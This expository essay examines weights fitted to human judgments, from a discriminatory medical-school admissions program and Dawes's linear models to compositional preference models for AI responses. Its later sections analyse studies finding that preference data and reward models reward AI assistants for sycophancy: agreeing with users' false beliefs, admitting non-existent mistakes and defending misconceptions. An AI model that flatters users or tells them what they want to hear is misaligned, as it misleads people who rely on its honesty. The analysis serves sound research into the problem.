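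The case partly supports the defenders of explicit weights. Staff could inspect the rule, but many of them did not know what was in it, and the school was still using the program two years after Evans complained. The penalty was also easier to prove because the program listed sex and ethnicity as separate items. If Franglen had left both out and kept adjusting the rest to match the panel, some of the penalty would probably have moved to other details that correlate with them, as in the example of the omitted factor. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention postal codes as a possible stand-in for ethnicity. Without the separate items, Collier would have had no box to change, and the Commission would have had a much harder case to prove.

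It is less clear why the panel marked these applicants down. Lowry and Macpherson consider whether selectors worried about foreign doctors' English, but say that everyone applying on this form would have had a good command of it. Franglen would have arrived at the same 15-point penalty whether selectors were mistaken about applicants' English or simply did not want them. Nobody had to determine which it was because the law ruled out the penalty in either case, but no such law covers most weights on the properties of an AI response.

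### Regression models of judges

Psychologists had been fitting rules to people's judgments long before Franglen, usually by regression. They wanted to know whether a model of an expert could make better predictions than the expert.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. From these scores alone, 29 clinical psychologists rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic. Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on the 11 scores to get that psychologist's weights, then used the weights to rate the patients again. On average, the psychologists' own ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses. The ratings computed from their weights correlated slightly better, at 0.31, even though the weights were fitted only to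 the psychologists' ratings and not to the diagnoses.

The reason is that a model applies the same weights every time, whereas a person gets bored or tired and rates the same case differently on different days. Goldberg makes this exact with a formula from earlier research on judgment:

accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores, which was 0.46 here. Rₛ is the correlation between a judge's ratings and the predictions of that judge's model, which averaged 0.77. G is the correlation between the model's predictions and those of the best weighted sum, which was 0.68. C measures any skill that a weighted sum can't capture, and was only 0.08.

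For the typical psychologist, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24, and the second adds about 0.05. The model has no second term, but its first term isn't multiplied by 0.77, so it reaches 0.31. Replacing the judge with the model removes the inconsistency but doesn't change G. If a judge always gives some score too much weight, the error lowers G, and the model repeats it. The best weights would have reached 0.46, so modelling closed only about a sixth of the gap between the typical psychologist and the best weighted sum.

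Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model fitted to the average correlated only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so modelling could remove little more, and it lost whatever skill the weighted sum did not capture. Neither averaging nor modelling would remove an error that all 29 shared.

This explains how Franglen could achieve his aim and still reproduce the discrimination. Fitting weights to hundreds of applications averages out selectors' random lapses but preserves a penalty they apply to every foreign name. Goldberg also had the diagnoses, so he could measure how far the judges' weights fell short. St George's compared its program only with the panel, and a developer who fits weights to preferences usually has only those human judgments for comparison too.

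### Do the fitted weights matter?

The success of these models suggested that experts had sound weights and merely applied them unreliably. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes how he and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974. They first put every predictor on the same scale. Then they kept the direction of each predictor and drew the size of its weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set. They also tried equal weights.

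The table shows the average correlation of each method with the true outcome. The last column uses weights fitted to the outcomes themselves and tested on new cases.

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
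| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses, laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The models beat the judges every time, but random weights beat the models in three of the five rows, and equal weights beat the models in all five. Knowing whether each predictor's weight should be positive or negative evidently helped a lot, and the judges' particular weights added little.

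The faculty ratings come from Dawes's 1971 admissions study of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated a few years after admission. The predictors were a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19, which makes this row look the worst for human judgment, rests on only 23 students because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. The standard error is therefore about 0.2, and the committee's true correlation could easily have been as high as the regression's.

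Equal weights do well because a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which correlate at 0.80 even if X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the two sums correlate at 0.93. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the sums correlate at only 0.50, so the argument needs predictors that are not negatively correlated.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, estimated how much predictive accuracy is lost by using equal weights instead of the true ones. He assumed k uncorrelated predictors on a common scale, with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced every weight with 0.5. He calculated an expected loss of k/96 of the variance in the outcome, but he left out the density of the even spread, which is 2 over this range, so the loss is actually k/48. With three predictors, the true weights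 would explain about 81% of the variance on average and equal weights about 75%. This still supports Wainer's conclusion that equal weights lose little accuracy, though less strongly than his own figure did.

### Conditions and objections

Dawes says that regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each predictor before its weights beat equal weights on new cases. The rows for student grades had 90 students and ten predictors, and equal weights predicted better. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 predictors, and regression predicted clearly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted twelve weights to 291 preferences, about 24 for each weight, but a choice between two responses carries less information than a numerical outcome. Many preference data sets are far larger. Einhorn and Hogarth, who also studied equal weights in the 1970s, would not use them when a large sample shows that the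 true weights differ. Wainer disagrees, because even perfectly known weights improve the prediction only a little.

Equal weights also depend on someone choosing the right predictors and directions. In the psychiatric data, equal weights on all 11 scores reached only 0.34. Goldberg reports that a formula that gave five of the scores equal weight, adding three and subtracting two, reached 0.44, almost as good as the best possible weights. At St George's, equal weights would not have protected applicants with foreign names if a foreign name had still counted against them, and might even have increased the penalty.

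Critics told Dawes that better experts would have beaten the models. He replied that only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did better than equal weights and that nobody had produced the better experts. The one published exception he knew of was a study in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg found that several of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they were fitted to. Goldberg's reanalysis is a fair reply to the exception, but it also shows that the result can depend on how the analyst scores the predictors.

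Another objection was that a correlation doesn't reflect how serious different mistakes are, such as rejecting a good applicant or admitting a weak one. Dawes answered that a school with a fixed number of places only needs a good ranking. That answer works for admissions, but less well for an evaluator of medical advice, where one dangerous answer may matter more than many slightly awkward ones.

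Dawes's favourite application was a dispute in Denver over police ammunition. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents feared worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which properties mattered and ballistics experts how each bullet scored on them, much as a developer might separate weights from atomic judgments. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman weighted all three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the standard one, and the city adopted it.

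It is a good example of separating facts from values, but a weaker example of neutral weights. The scores for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave two thirds of the total weight to what was nearly a single property. The compromise probably worked because the new bullet was better than the old one in every respect, so the parties could prefer it without agreeing on how much each property should count.

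### Good predictions from the wrong weights

Accurate prediction is weak evidence that fitted weights are right if equal or random weights predict about as well. If St George's had removed the penalties for sex and name but kept the number of interviews the same, up to 60 applicants a year would have gained interviews and the same number would have lost them. At least 1,880 of the 2,000 decisions, or 94%, would not have changed. It would therefore have been hard to tell the discriminatory rule from one without the penalties by measuring overall agreement.

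The choice of weights can still matter. If X and Y are unrelated and normally distributed, X + 2Y and 2X + Y rank a random pair of applicants the same way about 80% of the time, but only about 56% of the applicants in the top tenth on one score are in the top tenth on the other. A school that admits a small fraction of its applicants, or a developer who keeps the best of many drafts, selects from the top of the ranking, where even weights that predict about equally well can lead to quite different choices.

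## Compositional preference models: weights fitted to human choices

Go and colleagues fitted weights to people's choices between AI responses, much as Goldberg fitted them to psychologists' ratings. They call the result a compositional preference model. Their work is especially useful here because they publish two full sets of weights for the same choices, which differ a lot.

They chose 13 properties by hand, including factuality, readability and relevance, and prompted a language model to score each response from 1 to 10 on every property. Higher scores are always better, so a 10 on "biased" means not biased at all, and a positive weight on it rewards fairness. They added response length as a fourteenth property, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

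The choices came from 20,000 comparisons in each of two data sets. HH-RLHF contains pairs of responses by an AI assistant, and SHP contains pairs of replies to Reddit posts. In both, the preferred response is the one people found more helpful. Go and colleagues standardised the scores and fitted the logistic model to the choices, with a penalty on large weights.

They used two scoring models, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL, both now long out of date. For comparison, they fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL directly on the same choices to make an ordinary reward model.

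### The case for the method

In the main test, a small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Another language model, Claude 2, then compared that response with a random one of the 16. A reward model that selected at random would win about half the time.

| Reward model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP | Tracking under selection, HH-RLHF | Tracking under selection, SHP |
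|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 scores | 0.810 | 0.672 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 scores | 0.742 | 0.580 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Ordinary | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same language model and the same choices. The compositional model leads by more than three standard errors on HH-RLHF, but its lead on SHP could easily be noise. The GPT-3.5 win rates come from a single run. An ordinary reward model trained on a much larger data set reached 0.829 on HH-RLHF, so the compositional model's main advantage may be that it needs less data.

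The tracking columns come from a test of strong selection for high scores. Go and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true standard, relabelled the comparisons with it, and trained each type of model on the new labels. They then used each model to pick the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets, and checked whether the true score rose along with the model's own score. A value of 1 means the two always rose together. On SHP, the ordinary model's score was almost unrelated to the true one. The GPT-3.5 figures are slightly overstated, because that model chose among at most 16 responses while the others chose among up to 256.

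Go and colleagues also trained two compositional models and two ordinary ones, each pair on separate halves of the data with 10,000 comparisons per half. They then checked whether the two models in a pair gave similar scores to the responses that one of them had picked. The compositional models agreed closely even when picking from 256 responses, but the ordinary ones did not. A little over 500 comparisons were enough for stable agreement. Go and colleagues attribute this to the model having only 14 weights, which limits how much it can fit random variation in the sample.

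These are good results for such a simple method, but the win rates come from an AI judge rather than people, which Go and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They used Claude because it had not been involved in the scoring. However, they prompted it to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, all of which have close counterparts among the 13 properties. That probably favoured the compositional models over one that had to learn what people liked from the choices alone.

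In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) later tested the same 14 properties against people's actual choices, using GPT-4 as the scorer. The fitted model predicted 68.9% of held-out choices on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Two columns of weights

These are the weights that Go and colleagues report for HH-RLHF.

| Property (a high score is good) | GPT-3.5 scores | Flan-T5 scores |
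|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
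| Understands the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

They describe the orders as "generally consistent, except for a few features". Detail and factuality come second and third in both columns, but the rank correlation between the columns is only about 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Leaving out helpfulness, readability and context raises it to 0.71, so the comment is fair for the other eleven properties. However, the three excluded properties include the one with the largest weight in each column. A developer using the first column would conclude that people mainly want helpful, detailed answers, while one using the second would conclude that they mainly want attention to context and slightly dislike readable text.

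Both fits used the same people and the same choices, so the difference cannot come from what those people value. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain it, because the weight on readability moved by 0.30. By the calculation in the constructed example, a weight fitted to 10,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.05, even if its property correlates 0.9 with another.

The remaining explanation is a difference in the scores. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 may apply the word "readability" differently, or one may score it more accurately. Flan-T5 may also have been poor at scoring helpfulness, so that its context scores took over some of the weight, as fluency did for the invented rater who cared only about accuracy. This is a guess, since Go and colleagues did not check the scores for each property against human judgments. Either way, a fitted weight depends on both the raters and the scoring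 model.

Even a change of sign needs careful interpretation. The list contains both "readability" and "easy to understand", which are nearly the same. Their weights in the Flan-T5 column are −0.120 and 0.124, so a response that improves equally on both gains almost nothing in score. The negative weight describes the effect of improving readability while ease of understanding stays the same, and it is hard to say what that would look like.

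### Stable predictions, unstable weights

The models predict steadily even though their weights depend heavily on the scorer. Go and colleagues found that the properties mostly correlate positively, so this looks like the earlier case of accuracy and thoroughness, in which quite different weights predicted almost equally well. The weights on the 13 scored properties add up to 1.18 in the first column and 1.24 in the second. If length were equal, a response that scores one standard deviation higher on all 13 would therefore win 77% of the time under the first set and 78% under the second. The close match may be partly luck, but it is what we would expect from collinearity.

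Go and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about the history of the Mona Lisa. One answer correctly names Leonardo da Vinci and the Louvre, and the other attributes the painting to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. They report GPT-3.5's scores for both answers on five properties. The table applies both sets of weights to those scores, although the second set was meant for scores from Flan-T5.

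| Property | Lead of the correct answer | Contribution, first weights | Contribution, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.05 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Readability | 0.64 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Enough detail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factuality | 1.41 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Considers context | 2.83 | 0.12 | 1.19 |
| Total | | 0.76 | 1.47 |

Both totals favour the correct answer, but helpfulness and factuality make up about two thirds of the first, while context makes up four fifths of the second. The correct answer leads or ties on all five properties, so it would have won with any set of positive weights.

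The weights matter more when drafts differ on one property but not the others. If two drafts differ only in readability, and one scores two standard deviations higher, the first set of weights gives the more readable draft a 59% chance of winning, and the second gives it 44%. A developer who keeps the best of many drafts will often see such cases, because the top drafts tend to have similar total scores.

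Agreement between the two halves of the data therefore provides little evidence about the weights. That test compared total scores and kept the scoring model fixed. Go and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 reword the description of every property, and the Flan-T5 version's win rate fell only slightly, from 0.742 to 0.717. This test also compared the results of selection, not the weights. Neither test can detect a bias that the raters share.

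These problems don't come from regression itself, which can recover weights when graders have actually added up points. *Autorubric* (2026) used it to recover the points that teaching assistants had given for each criterion in students' answers to four questions. On three questions, the fitted weights were close to the rubric's 1 or 2 points per criterion and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. On the fourth, they explained only 54%, partly because 13 students with correct answers had received full marks without a tick against any criterion. People who choose between two chatbot answers usually haven't added up points, and there are no known weights to check the fitted ones against.

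### Helpfulness as one of the properties

The largest weight in the GPT-3.5 column is on helpfulness, a holistic judgment of the kind that the list of features was supposed to break into atomic ones. The scoring model had to assess whether a response "is helpful for the original poster", which is more or less the question the human raters had answered when they chose between responses.

On HH-RLHF, Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone reached a win rate of 0.707, compared with 0.742 for all 14 properties and 0.588 for the ordinary reward model. The gap between one property and 14 is smaller than its standard error. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model thus seems to come from prompting a language model to rate responses, and little, if any, from splitting the rating into 14 properties. Go and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model had too few comparisons to learn from, while the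 prompted model could draw on everything in its training.

Including helpfulness also changes what the other weights mean. The 0.187 weight on factuality is the value of being more factual *at the same level of helpfulness*. But a more factual answer will usually get a higher helpfulness score too. If each standard deviation of factuality raised the helpfulness score by half a standard deviation, the full value of factuality would be 0.187 + 0.5 × 0.246, or 0.31. The coefficient table isn't enough to calculate this full value, which also depends on how GPT-3.5 arrives at its helpfulness scores.

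The main objection to holistic items is that, if GPT-3.5 considers confident or flattering answers more helpful, the developer rewards confidence and flattery through a weight labelled "helpfulness". The developer could check for this by dropping the item and refitting, but the choices would still reflect whatever the raters liked, and the remaining properties would take up some of the item's weight. Go and colleagues tried shorter lists of one, three, six and ten properties, but every list included helpfulness as its first property.

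A milder version of the problem affects other items. The prompt for detail is about whether a response "provides enough detail to be helpful", so the detail score also depends on helpfulness. "Considers the user's context" is broad enough to cover many kinds of good answer. In the Mona Lisa example, the wrong answer scored lowest on context, although its main fault was naming the wrong painter.

### The weight on length

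Length has a positive weight in both columns, 0.101 and 0.075 per standard deviation, even though detail and specificity have their own positive weights. Go and colleagues included length because it helped on SHP. Being "not too long" also has a positive weight in both columns, so a longer answer gains on length but may lose on this property.

The positive weight on length could mean that raters liked long answers for their length. It could also arise because detail is scored with errors while tokens are counted exactly, so length partly stands in for detail. Either way, a developer who selects drafts with these weights will choose the longer of two drafts that score equally on everything else.

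### Discovering the properties automatically

A hand-made list omits whatever its makers did not think of. Bravansky and colleagues instead had language models produce the list. GPT-4o compared each of 1,000 preferred responses with five others and proposed properties that set it apart. After removing duplicates, they kept the 50 properties that best helped a smaller model reproduce the texts. They then had GPT-4 score responses on each property and fitted weights as Go and colleagues had done.

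The model predicted 65.5% of choices on HH-RLHF with 14 discovered properties and 68.1% with all 50, compared with 68.9% for the hand-made list. On SHP, it predicted 67.9% with all 50 and 65.9% with the hand-made list. With only five properties, it predicted 63.6% on HH-RLHF, which gave about three quarters of the gain over chance that all 50 achieved. This fits with *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable preference in six data sets.

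The discovered properties reveal more than the hand-made ones. On HH-RLHF, the fitted weights are positive for educational content (0.283), clear sections (0.206) and polite acknowledgment (0.187), and negative for references to external resources (−0.103). On SHP, they are positive for surprise (0.217) and a playful tone (0.159), and negative for admitting incomplete knowledge (−0.115). Few developers would choose to penalise an assistant for admitting what it doesn't know, and no item on Go's list could have shown this preference.

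Some of these weights probably reflect the raters' preferences. Movva and colleagues found with a different method that Reddit users favour jokes and informality while the HH-RLHF raters disfavour them. But Bravansky and colleagues tested robustness as Go and colleagues had, by comparing the total scores of models trained on separate halves of the data. They did not test whether the two halves would give similar individual weights.

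Their results also add to the doubts about AI judges, because better prediction of people's choices did not raise the win rate with an AI judge. Going from 14 to 50 properties on SHP improved prediction by about two points, but the win rate, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, fell from 68.5% to 55%. Some of that fall may be noise.

### Rubrics fitted to votes in 2026

More recent work fits the same regression to rubrics that language models write from human votes. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for generated images. A model explains why people preferred one image to another, turns the explanations into general criteria, and scores new images on them. The regression uses only 256 comparisons and a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Such a penalty tends to keep one of several nearly identical criteria and discard the rest, and with so few comparisons, chance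 may determine which one it keeps.

Kao and colleagues also found negative weights like the one on readability. Meeting some criteria lowered an image's score, even though the criteria came from explanations of what people liked. When they allowed only positive weights, accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 59.2% to 60.1% with one source of votes and from 56.8% to 58.2% with another. Fan and colleagues also require the fitted weights to be positive.

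Fixing the direction in advance is sensible, and Dawes's results suggest that the direction is most of what one needs to know. But the direction is then the developer's assumption rather than a finding from the votes, and fixing it can hide problems with the scores. If Go and colleagues had allowed only positive weights, the −0.120 on readability would have disappeared from the Flan-T5 column, but the scores that produced it would have been no better.

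Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, come closest to checking the judgments being weighted. They compared rubrics from six methods on four data sets, three with human votes and one, UltraFeedback, with AI feedback. With the 20 criteria their method discovered, the regression predicted 58% to 67% of held-out human choices and 80% of the AI ones. They also tested whether the scores held up when they changed the judge model, repeated the scoring or reworded the criteria. Three judges agreed only moderately when scoring with the *PReMISE* rubric, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

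But they fitted weights to the scores of only one judge, DeepSeek-V3, so their results do not show how much the weights would change with a different judge. Kao and colleagues likewise focus on accuracy and image quality in their main experiments, and do not test whether a different set of 256 votes would produce the same criteria and weights.

Roy and colleagues report one statistic about the weights themselves, which measures how similar they are in size and equals 1 when all are the same size. It averaged between 0.87 and 0.93 for the six methods. It cannot detect the instability in Go's table, because it does not depend on a weight's sign or on which property the weight belongs to. Go's two columns score 0.89 and 0.88 on the same measure.

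## A regression that found a reward for agreeing with the user, and its 2026 re-examination

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, fitted weights to human choices to learn why AI assistants are sycophantic. They did not plan to use the weights as a reward. They had tested five assistants, all now long out of date, and found that each tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. When a user objected to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined what that feedback rewarded.

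### Twenty-four questions about each pair

They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, one of the two data sets that Go and colleagues used. Claude 2 proposed properties that might matter, and the researchers merged near-duplicates into a list of 24, including truthfulness, relevance, politeness and humour. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response had more of each property, or that they were about equal. Two of the properties concern agreement. For these, GPT-4 judged which response "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs explicitly stated by the human", and which agrees better with those the human only implied.

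The model is the usual logistic one, with each difference d equal to 1, 0 or −1. The fit is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for each weight and updates it with the data. The prior was a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and its scale of only 0.01 makes it act as a strong penalty on the absolute size of every weight. With 15,000 comparisons and uncorrelated properties, it would pull each weight toward zero by roughly 0.03, which is enough to remove weak effects without changing strong ones much.

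The fitted model predicted 71.3% of 1,000 held-out choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, a difference too small for a test of this size to detect. That is an impressive result for a model built on two dozen readable questions, though it relies heavily on GPT-4's answers to them.

No single property changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive properties. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, which had a positive weight.

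### How firm is the weight on agreement?

Sharma and colleagues report only a combined result for the two agreement questions. The estimates of the two weights had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair, which suggested that the data could not separate them reliably. Adding the weights is a sensible response to collinearity, but it also makes agreement look larger in a ranking, because nobody added together the weights of the separate questions on whether a response is truthful, well supported, logically sound and rigorous. This affects where agreement ranks, but not the finding that it is rewarded.

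The researchers took the weak correlations between the other weights as a sign that they had enough data. This check can miss collinearity spread over many properties. If all 24 properties correlated at 0.7 with one another, any two weights would have a correlation of only about −0.04, but each weight would have about three times the variance it would have if the properties were uncorrelated. The sample is large enough that even then the standard error would be about 0.03 or 0.04, compared with a weight of 0.24.

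They also refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then refitted it without one property at a time to simulate an omitted factor. Agreeing with the user stayed near the top in all these refits, though being authoritative sometimes came first. Any two of the six samples share 80% of their comparisons, so some stability was guaranteed. Labeling the pairs with Claude 2 instead of GPT-4 gave "qualitatively similar results". This is more reassuring, given how much Go's weights changed with the scoring model.

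### The same weights as a reward

This regression is probably the best evidence that fitting weights can expose a bias. The 52-billion-parameter reward model predicted the same choices about as well, but only the regression identified the preference for agreement and measured its strength. A developer who sees that preference can then change the data.

If the developer instead uses the weights as a reward, best-of-n selection would always choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses, because it has the higher score, even though raters chose it only 56% of the time. When the user's belief is false, the weight on truthfulness counts against agreeing, and the outcome depends on which weight is larger and on what else differs between the responses.

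Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned partly from these comparisons, but did not train a model on their weights. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the selected drafts were consistently more sycophantic than those the same reward model picked when the conversation opened with a request for truthful answers. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give kinder feedback on arguments that users said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so the reward model can't be the only cause.

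The researchers then tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive defence of the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the defence, because the correction gave no explanation and the researchers had picked each defence from 4,096 drafts. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions the defence still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

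### Was the agreement warranted?

An assistant should agree with a user who correctly believes that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Under the 2023 questions, this counts as matching the user's beliefs, and so does agreeing with an error. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the preference for agreement is harmless, as in the first case.

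The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, as a grader. It listed the claims a user made, labelled each as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers kept only conversations in which the user made a claim, about 41,800 in all. These came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four responses, and the researchers turned those choices into pairs.

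| Data set | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points | More agreeable response wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Much of the weakness that Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe in the gaps comes from ties. When the two responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is no smaller than the 2023 effect, although the comparison is loose because only the 2023 figure adjusts for other properties. The two studies disagree more about what the preference means than about how large it is.

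The gaps look different once the pairs are divided by the kind of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is strong when the user is right and much weaker when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. This supports the paper's main conclusion, that much of the reward for agreement is deserved. Chatbot Arena doesn't fit that conclusion at all, because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. Its overall gap also rises from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes.

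The researchers report any cell with more than 100 comparisons, so some of these cells may be small. With about 100 comparisons, the standard error would be roughly 5 to 7 points, so the true difference could easily be zero for the −2.3 result, but not for the +23.4. Community Alignment's annotators don't reliably resist flattery either. Those in the United States preferred the more agreeable response by 10.1 points when users made invalid factual claims, but the less agreeable response by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves.

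The study also has a yes-or-no measure, which flags a response for *inappropriate agreement* if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Preferred responses were flagged more often than rejected ones, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Most pairs were again ties, with both responses flagged or neither. When exactly one response was flagged, people chose it about 58%, 55% and 50% of the time respectively. On average, these raters did not penalise inappropriate agreement. Arena voters did penalise the opposite fault. When exactly one response wrongly challenged a valid claim, they chose it only about 26% of the time.

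These results depend on the grader. Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses and discussed their disagreements, and the grader matched their majority on 92%. It flagged every case of inappropriate agreement, but also 24 of the 168 responses that the majority had cleared. On 99 further examples, it matched expert labels 93% of the time. Other graders agreed with it less often. When three language models judged which response in a pair was more agreeable, or that neither was, any two gave the same answer only 54% to 61% of the time. All three found positive overall gaps in every data set, so the totals are fairly reliable. The breakdown by validity is less reliable because it also depends on the grader's judgment of each claim.

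### What a single weight averages

A regression with only one question about agreement has to give the same weight to agreeing with users who are right and with users who are wrong. Suppose raters dislike sycophancy. They choose the agreeing response 62% of the time when the user is right, and the correction 60% of the time when the user is wrong. Suppose also that users are right in 80% of the pairs, and that the two responses differ only in whether they agree with the user or correct them. The weights then depend on how well the analyst scores truthfulness.

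| Truthfulness question | Weight on agreement | Weight on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.31 | – |
| Labels wrong in 20% of pairs | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Labels always right | 0.04 | 0.45 |

If the analyst leaves truthfulness out, these raters appear to want agreement because users are usually right. Including truthfulness with perfect labels makes the weight on agreement almost disappear. This is the best defence of the 2023 result, because that regression included truthfulness and should already have separated out much of the warranted agreement.

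But the defence works only if the labels are accurate. If a fifth of the pairs are mislabelled, the regression gives raters who prefer correction to flattery a weight of 0.24 on agreement, equal to the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found. They acknowledge that GPT-4's labels may contain errors, but think this matters little because the data set is large. A large data set does not remove this kind of bias, however. They checked labels by hand and found that GPT-4 did well, but they give no error rate, so it is hard to tell how much of their weight on agreement reflects warranted agreement that the truthfulness labels missed. A truthfulness question may not help at all with moral claims and personal preferences.

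If the weights in the middle row were used as a reward, a response that agrees with a false claim would have a net advantage of 0.04 over one that corrects it, even if the developer later scored truthfulness perfectly. The raters would have chosen the correction 60% of the time.

The obvious fix is to ask separate questions about agreement with correct claims and agreement with incorrect ones. In this example, the fit would give them weights of 0.49 and −0.41, which describe the raters exactly. Neither study fits such a model. Sharma and colleagues adjust for other properties but don't separate correct claims from incorrect ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate them but don't adjust for anything else.

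Even with two questions, the results would depend on who answered. HH-RLHF's crowd workers imagined themselves as the user, Arena's voters were real users, and Community Alignment recruited people in order to study differences in values. The responses they compared also came from different sources, so we can't attribute the differences in the table to the people alone. Still, a developer who fitted a weight for agreeing with invalid moral claims would probably get a clearly positive weight from Chatbot Arena and a weight near zero from Community Alignment.

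### Rubrics that define kindness as agreement

Wording also matters when a developer writes a rubric and trains on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from about 3,600 values that AI models express in real conversations and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, among them empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. Several of the rubrics included agreement with the user in the definition of the value. The rubric for supportiveness rewards responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favours responses that avoid corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

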